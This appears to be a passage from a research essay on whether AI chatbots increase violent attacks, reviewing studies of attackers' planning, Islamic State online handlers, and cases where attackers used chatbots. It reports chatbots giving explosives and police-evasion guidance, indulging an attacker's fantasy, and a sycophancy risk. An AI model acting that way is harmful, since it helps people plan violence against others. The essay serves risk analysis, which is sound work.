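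The evidence for this curve is thin. Righetti drew on a small number of terrorist plots, data about how attackers prepared, and a survey of forecasters, then compared the results with how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. The share of people who would last a year could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percent. Still, people very likely do drop out of long, frustrating projects.

Attrition also makes capability hard to separate from motivation. A person who gives up after the third failed attempt lacked both the skill to succeed and the will to try again. By making the work easier, AI could raise both c and q. A stabbing involves hardly any technical work, so there is little attrition of this kind for a chatbot to prevent.

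Even for biological weapons, it is doubtful that capability is the tighter constraint. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already engineer a virus and overcome the practical obstacles. Almost none of them want to, and Righetti puts the chance that any of them attempts an attack in a given year at only about 1 percent. Klempner's claim is more convincing if it is about what AI could change. In Righetti's scenario, AI increases the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, and the assumed doubling in willingness among non-experts is a side effect of that increase.

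Something other than a lack of knowledge must hold people back from simple attacks, even those meant to kill many people. Most drivers already know enough to attempt an attack like the one in Nice, yet very few do. In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* (2010), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that plots are difficult to carry out, but he gives more weight to the small number of terrorists.

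Some of the disagreement comes from whether attacks are judged by how often they happen or by how many people they could kill. Most attacks use methods that people already know, and none of the 41 attacks whose method Europol specified for 2025 involved a chemical or biological weapon. Klempner is concerned with rare attacks that could kill many more people. Even a small increase in the number of people able to carry out those attacks could matter more than a large increase in stabbings.

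Bombs are between these extremes. If one in five willing people could build a working bomb, perfect knowledge could multiply the harm by up to five. Both kinds of test would then be worthwhile, because a chatbot could increase bombings either by teaching the other four or by making more people willing to try.

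## What studies of attackers say about planning

Even people who use simple methods tend to think about an attack for days or weeks beforehand, and sometimes for years. Researchers have reconstructed these periods from police files, court records and news reports. Their work is the best evidence on what besides knowledge determines whether someone goes through with an attack, although it covers people who gave up much less thoroughly than people who attacked.

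### The pathway to violence

The standard model of this process grew out of research on assassins. According to KUNC's public radio report *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), four little-publicised cases of would-be assassins had worried the US Secret Service, and its leaders wanted to know more about how such people behave. The psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil then studied all 83 people known to have attacked, or approached in order to attack, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949.

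In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Fein and Vossekuil traced how each person moved from the idea of an attack to the attack itself. They concluded that every case followed a train of thought and action that other people could often have noticed. They also found that attackers rarely had political motives. In a passage quoted by Good Authority, a political science website, they name Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert F. Kennedy in 1968, as the one possible exception among those who acted alone.

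Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston arranged the process into six stages in their 2003 handbook *Contemporary Threat Management*:

- Grievance: the person feels wronged, whether or not anyone has wronged them.
- Ideation: they come to see violence as an answer to the grievance.
- Research and planning: they choose a target and work out how to attack it.
- Preparation: they get a weapon and anything else the plan requires.
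- Breach: they get past whatever protects the target, such as a guard or a locked door.
- Attack.

Threat assessors use these stages to judge how far someone has gone and where to step in. The model doesn't predict that a person at one stage will reach the next. Most people with a grievance never consider violence, and those who do may skip a stage, stall for years or turn back.

Nearly all the technical work in a bombing falls under planning and preparation, so a chatbot's instructions would help most at those stages. Someone who intends to use a kitchen knife can finish both in an afternoon.

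### Radical opinion and radical action

Far more people approve of political violence than commit it. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko therefore describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom, then people who sympathise with it, then people who think it justifies violence, and people who feel a personal duty to take part at the top. The action pyramid has people who do nothing for the cause at the bottom, then people who campaign legally, then people who break the law, and people who attack civilians at the top.

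Someone can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. A person may believe all their life that attacks are justified and never act, while another with few political views may join in out of loyalty to a friend or for the excitement. The estimates given earlier fit this pattern. Righetti's highest estimate was that 1 in 6,000 people with extreme beliefs act violently in a given year.

Sympathisers have ordinary reasons for not acting. Holding an opinion carries almost no risk, whereas attackers usually lose their freedom or their lives, and a sympathiser can always leave the fighting to someone else.

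In *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists*, Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman (2017) also treat adopting violent beliefs and planning an attack as separate processes. They use McCauley and Moskalenko's term "unfreezing" for the loss of everyday routines and relationships, for example through divorce, bereavement or prison, which leaves a person with less to lose by turning to violence.

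Lindekilde and colleagues give the example of the man who killed two people in Copenhagen in 2015. He had left prison with few social ties and immediately asked social services to help him find a job. No help came, and they think this may have triggered the shootings. Nobody can know whether a job would have stopped him. But if they are right, the attack followed a change in his situation, not in what he knew about weapons.

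Because opinion and action are separate, changes in users' opinions are an unreliable measure of a chatbot's influence on violence. A chatbot could make thousands of users slightly more approving of violence without causing an attack. It could also push a user who had approved of violence for years to act, and an opinion survey would show no change in that person.

### Sixty-three active shooters

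*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), published by the FBI, examined 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. The researchers started from 160 such incidents that the FBI had already identified. They kept the cases whose police files had enough background, such as interviews with relatives, employment records and the attacker's own writings. They left out shootings that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that got out of hand.

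Attackers in the 63 cases killed more people on average than those in the other 97. Their attacks also happened more often in schools and houses of worship, and ended more often with the attacker's suicide.

Two researchers read each file and independently coded 104 variables. A third, more experienced coder also read it, and the three met to settle disagreements. If the file contained no evidence on a point, they recorded the answer as unknown.

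They separated planning from preparing. Planning included the decision to use violence, the choice of victims and practical questions such as transport. Preparing meant getting the means, such as a gun, ammunition or body armour. The table's last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares of all 63 shooters, depending on what happened in the unknown cases.

| Activity | Cases with a known duration | A week or longer | Share of known cases | Possible share of all 63 |
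|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 34 | 26 | 77% | 41% to 87% |
| Preparing | 46 | 21 | 46% | 33% to 60% |

The often-repeated figure of 77 percent therefore comes from 34 people. It may be too high, since someone who plans for months probably leaves more evidence than someone who plans for two days. Silver and colleagues found some sign of planning in every file, partly because they had excluded spontaneous shootings.

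Planning periods include the time spent deciding whether to attack, so a long one doesn't mean that the person had a lot to learn. Getting a weapon was rarely difficult. Forty percent of the 63 shooters legally bought a gun for the attack, and another 35 percent already had one. Only 13 had clearly studied earlier attacks, although this was unclear from the files in nearly half the cases.

Silver and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 stressors per shooter in the year before the attack, leaving out minor problems and any that nobody had recorded. The most common were poor mental health (62 percent of shooters), money (49 percent), work (35 percent), and conflict with friends or peers (29 percent). "Poor mental health" means visible signs of problems such as depression, anxiety or paranoia. The researchers could confirm a diagnosis for only 16 people, three of whom had a psychotic disorder,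 and could not tell whether another 23 had been diagnosed.

Fifty of the shooters had an identifiable grievance, usually a personal one. In 21 cases it was about how another person had treated them, and in ten it was about an employer. Ideology or hatred of a group accounted for less than 7 percent of all cases. At least 22 of the 50 had also experienced a triggering event, such as a romantic rejection or the loss of a job. Silver and colleagues think these events affected when the person attacked more than whether they attacked.

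Few of the shooters were isolated. About two thirds lived with someone, and 86 percent had significant face-to-face contact with at least one person in the year before the attack. In every case somebody had noticed worrying behaviour, and in just over half the shooter had disclosed an intent to commit violence.

In 83 percent of cases, at least one of those people spoke to the shooter about what they had noticed, and in 54 percent at least one did nothing. In 51 percent someone told an authority other than the police, and in 41 percent someone told the police. The figures overlap because several people often noticed the same shooter and responded differently.

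Talking to these 63 people didn't prevent their attacks, but that isn't evidence that talking fails in general. The study included only people who carried out attacks, so it left out anyone whose wife or friend had talked them out of a shooting.

### Lone-actor terrorists

*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examines 55 lone actors in Europe and North America, coded on 198 variables. About three quarters of them carried out an attack, and the authorities arrested the others at an advanced stage. At least 71 percent had some kind of plan, and 11 percent acted spontaneously.

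The typical order of events differed slightly from the pathway model. Signs of violent intent appeared first, on average years before the attack. Many of the 55 then began to gather weapons before they gave much thought to a target. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that some people may fit their intentions to what they feel able to do, rather than the reverse. The dates behind these averages are incomplete, so the order is tentative. If this account is right, a person's belief about what they can do helps create the intention to attack.

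Many of the 55 had little skill with their weapons. Fifteen percent had a military or paramilitary background, 35 percent had taken firearms training and 33 percent had practised shooting on their own. Information on training and practice was missing for about three in ten. Schuurman and colleagues think limited expertise may explain why lone actors kill fewer people than groups do, which supports the earlier point that good advice could make a simple attack deadlier. But the lack of skill evidently didn't deter these people.

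Technical learning was much more common in the United Kingdom. In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues drew on information from police files, intelligence reports and interviews with case officers to study 49 people who carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism between 1995 and 2015. About 82 percent had learned about attack methods online, and 16 percent had received hands-on training. Investigators found bomb-making manuals in the homes or on the property of 71 percent.

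These figures are good evidence that many would-be attackers look for technical knowledge, at least when they plan to use a bomb. They probably overstate how common this is, because possessing such a manual can itself be a crime in the UK, and some people become police cases for having one. The sample is also broader than "lone actor" implies. VOX-Pol's *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* explains that it includes people whom a group had trained and equipped, as well as pairs, who often formed when one person recruited the other for the attack.

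About 88 percent of the same people had also consumed propaganda from a wider movement, 29 percent had read material by or about other lone-actor terrorists, and nearly 35 percent wrote online that they wanted to copy other terrorists. The internet was their source for instructions, justification and examples to imitate. It would be hard to work out afterwards which mattered most, and the same would be true if a chatbot supplied all three.

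*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used specialist risk assessments of 143 convicted extremists to compare people who attacked alone, in pairs and in groups. Lone attackers and pairs were more likely than group members to have mental health problems. Lone attackers were also the least effective at carrying out attacks, according to *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (Jacques, 2024). A group can supply skill, practical help and encouragement, so this result alone can't show which of these the lone attackers lacked.

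### Terrorists compared with mass murderers

Most of these studies describe a single kind of attacker. But in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020) combined data on 68 American lone-actor terrorists and 115 solo mass murderers. They used cluster analysis, which groups cases by which traits occur together, to see whether the two kinds fell into separate groups.

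Terrorists and mass murderers separated only in part. When the researchers grouped attackers by how they prepared, for example, they found six clusters, each containing both types. Terrorists made up 37 percent of the whole sample but two thirds of the cluster with the most travel, training and dry runs. A quarter of the mass murderers, but only 3 percent of the terrorists, were in a cluster of people who were obsessed with some event and had a history with the place they attacked. The clusters also overlapped a good deal, scoring only 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1, where higher numbers mean more distinct clusters.

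One cluster consists of 23 people who had stockpiled weapons but showed few other signs of preparation. About one in eight attackers of each kind belonged to it. Clemmow and colleagues suggest that these attackers may have been more impulsive and needed little planning because they already had the weapons. Most adults likewise already have the means to attack with a knife or a car.

Terrorists were also much more likely to be in the cluster with the most contact with other extremists or criminals (43 percent, compared with 7 percent of the mass murderers). People with more contacts tended to prepare differently. Clemmow and colleagues think contacts, more than ideology itself, make a person feel capable of an attack and so keep up the motivation to carry it out, but they didn't measure how capable anyone felt.

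Some of the difference also has a simpler explanation in how people entered the dataset. Mass murderers were included only if they had killed at least four people, but terrorists could be included for planning an attack. The terrorist group could therefore contain people whom the police caught while preparing, and they will naturally show a lot of preparation.

Still, the overlap is a good reason to consider political and personal attackers together, and a small study of language also supports this. In *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, Wright, Lane and Shults (2026) analysed 18 extremist manifestos for signs of identity fusion, in which people can't separate themselves from a group or cause. They expected writers with personal grievances to show less of it than ideological writers, but the two groups scored about the same. Manifesto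 writers are unusual, however, since only 30 percent of the shooters the FBI studied left a statement of any kind.

Impulsiveness may be a more useful way to classify attackers than motive. Lindekilde and colleagues classified ten of 33 lone-actor terrorists as "volatile", meaning impulsive people with short bursts of political or religious interest and often a history of violent crime. The other 23 were active in extremist circles but pursued their own plans. The researchers suggest that police may need to intervene quickly with a volatile person but may have time to collect more evidence on the others. A volatile person probably also has less time to be influenced by long conversations, including those with a chatbot.

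### Obstacles other than knowledge

Schuurman and colleagues built their study on the idea that an attack happens only if a person stays motivated to act and keeps believing they can succeed until the attack. This belief is different from knowledge. A person can know how to stab someone and still be sure they would freeze, or be confident in a plan that has no chance.

Some attackers may try to settle this doubt by testing themselves. Clemmow and colleagues found that many people committed other violence in the run-up to their attack, including almost everyone in one cluster of 34. They interpret this violence as a way to prepare psychologically and test one's resolve. In some cases, it may just have been part of an existing pattern of violence.

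Moral reluctance is another obstacle. Schuurman and colleagues count overcoming it as part of becoming capable of an attack, alongside getting a weapon and learning to use it. They argue that extremist ideology and repeated exposure to violent material can weaken it. They also cite research suggesting that overcoming it is harder for someone alone than for a member of a group, whose companions keep telling them that violence is right and that it works.

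At least 78 percent of the 55 lone actors studied had found encouragement or justification from outside sources, mostly ideological material or the example of earlier attackers. But only two had received outside pressure or guidance to attack. The 78 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many people read the same material and did not attack. If lone actors do struggle more with moral reluctance, a chatbot that provided some of the reassurance a group gives could matter more to them than to anyone else. Nobody has tested this on people who were considering an attack.

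Attachments to other people can also restrain an attacker. At least 60 percent of the lone actors faced some constraint when choosing a target. The constraint was usually practical, such as security, but for some it was the chance that friends or relatives would get hurt.

### People who turn back

The best evidence on what stops people would come from those who started on the pathway and then left it. *Averting Targeted School Violence*, published by the Secret Service in 2021, analyzed 67 plots against American schools that were discovered before anyone carried them out. But being stopped by the police is different from changing one's mind. Some of those students might have backed out anyway, and others would have gone ahead. People who quietly drop the idea usually leave no police file.

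Even some people who did attack showed hints of ambivalence. The Copenhagen gunman asked for help with a job. Thirty of the FBI's 63 shooters had shown signs of suicidal thinking or behaviour, mostly within a year of the attack, and Silver and colleagues regard this as an opportunity to intervene. The lone-actor terrorists' intent often became visible so early that Schuurman and colleagues think others might still have talked them out of attacking. These findings suggest that many attackers went through a long period in which a conversation could have made an attack more or less likely, though they don't prove that the attackers were undecided.

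### Limits of the evidence

Almost all these studies look back at people who attacked or came close. They can show how common a grievance is among attackers, but not how likely a person with a grievance is to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people in a million will carry out a shooting, and that 8 of those 10 have a serious grievance, as do 5 percent of everyone else. About 50,000 people would have a serious grievance, and only about 1 in 6,250 of them would attack. For this reason, Silver and colleagues warn against using their findings as a checklist.

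Comparison groups are rare. The FBI study compares its shooters with the general population only on mental health and suicidal behaviour, and Clemmow and colleagues compare one kind of attacker with another. A proper test would compare attackers with people who had similar grievances, beliefs and access to weapons but did not attack anyone.

Hindsight is also a problem. After a shooting, investigators look for a grievance, and relatives remember remarks they would otherwise have forgotten. Schuurman and colleagues' coding adds further uncertainty because one researcher did it, without a formal check on whether others would have coded the cases the same way.

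How a study treats missing information can greatly change its results. Clemmow and colleagues, who relied on news reports and court records, counted a trait as absent if no source mentioned it. Under that rule, the share of shooters in the FBI's study who planned for a week or longer would fall from 77 percent to 41 percent.

The studies also overlap in authors and cases. Paul Gill co-wrote the British study and those led by Schuurman and Clemmow. Schuurman and colleagues took most of their cases from an earlier dataset of Gill's, and Lindekilde and colleagues took theirs from Schuurman's. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams studying separate cases.

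Finally, the data are old. The FBI's cases end in 2013, Schuurman's and the British team's in 2015, and Clemmow's in 2016. Even the convictions that Kenyon and colleagues studied end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The attackers who looked for encouragement online therefore found it in other people, or in what other people had written. If police impressions of faster radicalisation are correct, the long planning periods in these samples may also no longer be typical.

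## Human coaches who guided attackers online

The closest human precedent for a chatbot that accompanies a would-be attacker is the online handler of the Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014. IS members there talked privately with sympathisers in other countries, sometimes for months, and urged them to carry out attacks at home. Some researchers thought this had changed terrorism because handlers were involved in so many plots, while others thought it made little difference because so few of the plots killed anyone. Neither the number of plots nor the number that killed anyone shows whether the conversations led people to attack who otherwise would not have, which is the important question for simple attacks.

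### What the handlers did

HSToday, a homeland security website, describes "virtually planned" plots as those in which IS operatives gave the attacker encouragement, instructions or advice through sustained online contact. The definition excludes attackers with closer ties to the group, such as those who had trained or fought with it. Researchers have called the operatives virtual planners, virtual entrepreneurs and cybercoaches.

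Contact usually had to begin on open social media, where a sympathiser praised IS or wrote to one of its members. The two then moved to encrypted messages. *ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) describes a fairly organised system in which IS assigned handlers to regions based on their nationality and languages.

Earlier propagandists had mostly addressed audiences rather than individuals. The recorded sermons of Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen, influenced many extremists, but he generally had to hope that a listener would act. He did write to a few people individually, including Nidal Hasan, who attacked the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009. According to Mullins (2017), in *Lone-actor vs. Remote-Controlled Jihadi Terrorism*, their contact covered the ideological justification for violence but not planning.

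Handlers made this kind of exchange routine. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman argue that constant contact created a feeling of intimacy between people who had never met. A handler could respond to doubts as they came up and apply some of the social pressure that members of a terrorist cell put on one another. Their reading of the cases is plausible, but nobody measured the doubts or the pressure.

The best-known English-language handler was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined IS in Syria. The table lists the main kinds of help he and another handler, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, gave.

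| Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|
| Encouragement | Hussain replied with approval at each stage of an Ohio man's preparations |
| Religious permission | A man in New York asked whether his friend could deliberately die in an attack, and Hussain said yes |
| Choice of target | Hussain gave the Ohio man the name and address of an American soldier |
| Timing | Al-Sudani told a man in Rochester, New York, to attack on New Year's Eve |
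| Practical advice | Hussain sent a British delivery driver a bomb-making manual |
| Recognition | Al-Sudani promised to vouch for the Rochester man with IS after the attack |

Of these, only the practical advice is clearly knowledge uplift. The soldier's address was information too, but it taught no skill.

Handlers could also find a new role for someone who hesitated. Sarah Hervouët, a 23-year-old in southern France, had written her will and farewell letters for an attack in which she expected the police to kill her, but then lost the will to do it. Her handler, Rachid Kassim, put her in touch with women who were preparing a different attack in Paris, which failed. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman use her case to show how quickly a handler could adapt. It also shows that someone who has written farewell letters can still back out, at least until somebody offers an alternative.

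### How many plots involved a handler

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Reach of ISIS's Virtual Entrepreneurs into the United States*, drew on more than 115 court cases against American supporters of IS. At least eight of the 38 IS-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017 (21 percent) involved a handler. Six other cases, including attempts to travel to Syria, bring their total to 14 cases involving 19 people.

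The share was higher in Europe. In *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016) examined a separate set of 38 plots and attacks linked to IS between 2014 and October 2016. Of these, 19 reportedly involved online instruction. They concluded that more terrorists were receiving instruction online than before, but that it was too early to speak of a new paradigm in recruitment.

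Like the studies of attackers, these figures cover only known plotters, so they don't show how often talking to a handler led to a plot. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman report that Indian intelligence officials believed one handler was in touch with more than 800 people in India. Many of those exchanges may have been brief, but the number suggests that a lot of contact led to no plot.

Coaching was also rare among the lone actors whom Schuurman and colleagues studied, though most of those cases came before IS had handlers.

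### One man who agreed and one who refused

Munir Abdulkader, the Ohio man in the table, was 21 and wanted to join IS in Syria. In spring 2015 he began taking direction from Hussain. According to the prosecutor, Hussain helped steer him towards an attack in the United States once they decided that going to an airport had become too dangerous. Hussain first proposed killing the soldier, and then attacking a police station as well.

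Abdulkader reported each step and asked Hussain for practical details, some of which he could easily have found himself. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens write that this kind of real-time support kept recruits involved and made them feel part of a movement. Abdulkader may have wanted attention more than answers, though his messages can't prove it. The accomplice he had found was an FBI informant, and the FBI arrested Abdulkader before he could attack anyone.

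Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota talked online with Hussain and another British handler, Reyaad Khan, in 2014 and 2015. They asked him to carry out an attack in the United States, and he refused. He lied to the FBI about these contacts, and in January 2017 a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison for it. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens count him among their 19 people, so their total includes at least one person the handlers failed to persuade.

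The account of his refusal comes from his lawyer, who told the court that his client had resisted the recruiters and then "panicked" in front of the FBI, the Star Tribune reported. But he pleaded guilty to making false statements, not to planning an attack for IS, which fits that account.

MPR News' *Minnesotan gets 3 years for lying about contact with ISIS* (2017) describes a dispute about what contact with IS had meant to the defendant. A psychologist hired by the defence diagnosed him with a personality disorder that made him want to be the centre of attention, and his lawyer said that talking to IS made him feel important. A court-appointed expert found that he had developed a jihadist identity but put his risk of reoffending at low to medium. Prosecutors thought him dangerous, partly because he had since threatened to blow up a pharmacy during what his lawyer called a drunken, jealous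 rant.

If the defence was right, Ali-Skelton got what he wanted from the conversations alone, without an attack. A handler's attention might satisfy some people in this way, though it might push others towards violence.

### Mueller's case against the handlers

Later in 2017 the political scientist John Mueller reviewed the American and European cases and concluded that the handlers had accomplished very little.

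His main objection is that handlers had almost no control over the people they coached, many of whom were naive, talkative, incompetent or mentally ill. The man in Rochester, Emanuel Lutchman, had no job or money, had spent most of the previous ten years in prison, had attempted suicide several times, and had apparently stopped taking his psychiatric medication. Al-Sudani, thousands of miles away, could not properly judge these problems or make up for them.

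The advice was often bad as well. IS handlers spent at least 17 months trying to get a small group in India to attack, and supplied it with rusty pistols and unusable ammunition. In 2017 handlers helped two brothers in Sydney build a bomb for an airliner. Australian police said airport security would certainly have detected the bomb, but they also said it was a working device, so this case supports Mueller's argument less strongly. It suggests that coaching could sometimes give untrained people a capability they lacked, at least when the handlers also supplied the materials.

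Online coaching was also vulnerable to informants, because recruits and handlers had to find each other in public, where the FBI could find them too. In five of the seven American plots that Mueller examined, the plotter was also in touch with an informant or undercover agent. All three of Lutchman's supposed accomplices worked for the FBI, and they gave him the money for his supplies. In another case, al-Sudani introduced his recruit to an informant.

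Finally, the deadliest attacks mostly lacked this kind of coaching. The vast majority of people killed by terrorists in Europe between 2014 and 2016 died in three attacks. Cells trained and sent by IS carried out two of them. The third was the truck attack in Nice, and no evidence had become public that the driver had communicated with terrorists abroad. The seven American plots killed no one except, in some cases, the plotters. Mueller found only one fatal attack in Europe in which a handler clearly seemed to have played a substantial part, the murder of an 85-year-old priest by two teenagers in northern France.

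Other researchers' data support the same conclusion. In Mullins's database of jihadist attacks in Western countries from January 2012 to March 2017, attacks with remote help killed slightly fewer people on average than those by lone actors and independent groups. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) reports that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than attacks by returning foreign fighters, but it describes attacks in Southeast Asia as a possible warning.

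Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, interpret early failures differently. They argue that violent groups usually do badly with a new technology at first, then improve as the technology does, until governments and companies develop countermeasures. On this view, handlers' first plots are a poor guide to how well they will do later. The warning is reasonable but hard to test. The researchers say that a group may never get past the early failures, so a run of failed plots fits their model whether or not the group is learning.

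Mueller argues convincingly that talking to someone online is a poor substitute for training, and many of the failures involved bombs or elaborate plans. His argument is much weaker for low-information attacks, and the one clear success he identifies was an attack with knives. He accepts that an authority figure who tells someone to go out and stab people may provide some motivation, but he does not consider that much of a contribution. For an attack that needs no training, it could be the most important contribution a coach makes.

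Average deaths are also the wrong measure of a coach's effect on willingness. Suppose ten people attack without coaching and kill two people each. Coaching then persuades five less capable people to attack, and each kills one person. The average falls from 2 deaths per attacker to about 1.7, but the total rises from 20 to 25. Mullins's figures could therefore be correct even if handlers had increased the number of attacks.

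### What would show that coaching caused an attack

Contact with a handler before an attack is weak evidence that the handler caused the attack, because people who already intend violence are more likely to seek out a handler. Elton Simpson, one of two gunmen who attacked a cartoon contest in Garland, Texas, in 2015, had exchanged messages with Hussain and another IS supporter. But he had tried to join a jihadist group in Somalia in 2009, years before IS had handlers.

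The best evidence would come from comparing sympathisers who had a handler with similar ones who didn't. But handlers probably spent more time on the people who seemed most ready to act, which would make coaching look more effective than it was.

Dated messages can help show whether a handler made a difference in an individual case. The handler probably did if the person had no plan before the contact, or had dropped a plan and resumed it right after the handler answered their doubts. The evidence would be stronger if this happened more than once. If the person had already chosen a victim, obtained a weapon and set a date, the handler probably added little.

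A handler's influence is easier to trace in the details of an attack than in the decision to attack. Lutchman got the date for his attack from al-Sudani, and Abdulkader got his first target from Hussain. Mullins writes that a handler's guidance "almost certainly" affects both willingness and operational decisions. The evidence for an effect on operational decisions is good. An effect on willingness is plausible, but it depends on what the person would have done alone.

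Informants and undercover agents make the American cases even harder to interpret. They may offer a plotter companionship, money and apparent approval, all of which a handler also offers. When a plotter has had contact with both, nobody can tell which of them kept the plan going, or whether the plotter would have continued without either.

The deaths of handlers provide a rough natural experiment. Air strikes killed Hussain and at least three other handlers, most of them in 2015 and 2016. The number of American plots with a handler fell from six in 2015 to one in 2016. One would expect this drop if handlers had been causing plots, but IS was also losing territory, and some 2016 cases had not reached court when Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens counted them. The people whom handlers would have coached might also have planned attacks by themselves. A fall in the total number of plots, soon after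 the deaths and mainly in the countries those handlers covered, would be better evidence.

Ali-Skelton's refusal shows only that coaching doesn't always work. The causal claim is true as long as coaching made the difference for some people. The published cases make that likely, but they don't show how many such people there were.

### How a chatbot differs from a handler

A chatbot is far more available than a human handler, since it can answer at any hour and talk to any number of people at once. The IS group that tried hardest to reach Americans had about a dozen members, who could each keep up only a few close conversations. Handlers concentrated on people who already sympathised with IS, whereas most chatbot users have no interest in violence. But because chatbots reach so many more people, they could influence as many attacks even with a much weaker effect on each user.

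Intent is the difference that most favours chatbots. Handlers wanted attacks to happen, so they proposed targets, set dates and looked for ways to keep hesitant recruits involved. Companies generally train their chatbots to refuse such help, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't seek out strangers and suggest violence. The greater risk is sycophancy, where the model goes along with what the user already wants. But a sycophantic model might also agree with a user who was having second thoughts, which a handler like Kassim would not do. These differences would not apply to a chatbot set up as a recruiter. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues predicted in 2019 that violent groups would probably use AI for recruitment.

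Handlers also had authority that a chatbot lacks. Hussain had gone to Syria and joined the group he praised, which Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens say gave him credibility with people who wanted religious rulings as well as practical answers. A chatbot has taken no such risk and holds no religious office. Some users may still trust it because it seems knowledgeable and impartial, and persuasion experiments can test how much they trust it.

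An ordinary chatbot also can't offer membership of a real group. IS could accept a recruit's pledge, publish his video and claim his attack, so he could expect people he admired to hear about it. A chatbot can imitate a comrade in a role-play, but it can't provide that audience. This limit matters less for attackers with a private grievance, such as most of the shooters in the FBI study, who had no organisation like IS with handlers waiting to coach them. A chatbot will talk to them as readily as to anyone else and would be the first coach available to them, so the IS cases may be of little use in understanding them.

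Human coaches and chatbots also expose a would-be attacker to the police in different ways. Contact with a known IS member was suspicious in itself, and Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman acknowledge that it increased the risk of interception even when the messages were encrypted. Using a chatbot attracts no such suspicion, and a person who confides in one instead of looking for a human coach is less likely to meet an undercover agent. But the company that runs a chatbot can often examine the conversations, which an outsider usually can't do with encrypted messages between two people. That access can lead to discovery only if the company looks for signs of planned violence and tells someone who can intervene.

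## Attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot

Companies that run chatbots usually keep the conversations, so an attacker who used one may leave a fuller record than people coached by IS handlers. Very little of that record is public. For most known attacks, the public material consists of a few sentences from investigators, which journalists and researchers have repeated. Long extracts are available for only one attack, the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and lawyers suing the chatbot's maker selected them.

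### Windsor Castle, 2021

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent several weeks talking to "Sarai", a character on the AI companion app Replika. He described the plot as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians. He also thought of himself as an assassin from *Star Wars* and expected to be reunited with Sarai after death. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, calls the chatbot "overly pliant" and reports the allegation that it indulged this fantasy.

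The Replika of 2021 was much less capable than today's chatbots and probably couldn't have given Chail much useful information about crossbows. If it affected him, it probably did so by making the fantasy more vivid or more acceptable. But Chail also had mental health problems, which could explain both the attack and his attachment to Sarai.

Allen's account of Chail's case, which went through the British courts, is a researcher's summary rather than a judge's finding. In December 2025, Allen considered Chail's the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise themselves towards political violence, though a case in the French courts suggested something similar. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, claimed only that the chatbot appears to have conversed about planning the attack, which is easier to establish from messages than an effect on Chail's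 beliefs.

### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tira

In January 2025 a 37-year-old military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, killing only himself. Investigators' logs showed that he had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. As one would expect with a bomb, the chatbot's help was mostly information, although the advice on evading the police also helped with secrecy.

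Less is known about two other attacks in 2025, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers in Tira. Allen lists both, along with a foiled plot in Singapore, as cases in which extremists talked to an AI system while planning. Allen writes that AI helped with explosives and other parts of planning in these cases, but does not say what help each person got. It is reasonable to guess that the Palm Springs attacker got help with explosives. The Tira case is more interesting here because nobody needs a chatbot to learn how to use a knife, but what the attacker got from the conversation is unknown.

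Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, built a database of that year's plots and attacks in which someone used AI for operational planning. They found that people used AI to learn, to visualise scenarios (for example by making images of the planned attack) and to refine tactics through conversation. Visualising an attack could serve as rehearsal, while the other two uses are mainly informational. The database would miss an attacker who wanted only encouragement from AI.

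### The Pirkkala school stabbing

In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three female classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to Security Management, which relies on an analysis by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, the attacker had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan.

It doesn't take months to learn how to stab someone, but some of the help may still have been practical, because planning an attack involves more than learning to use the weapon. The work on the manifesto is harder to classify. Repeatedly polishing a justification for violence might strengthen the writer's belief in it, and going over the plan might make the attack feel familiar. Or the attacker may have already decided to attack, and the chatbot may have done little more than a spellchecker would. The chatbot's replies would help settle this, particularly any that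 praised or objected to the argument.

### The question asked before the Florida shooting

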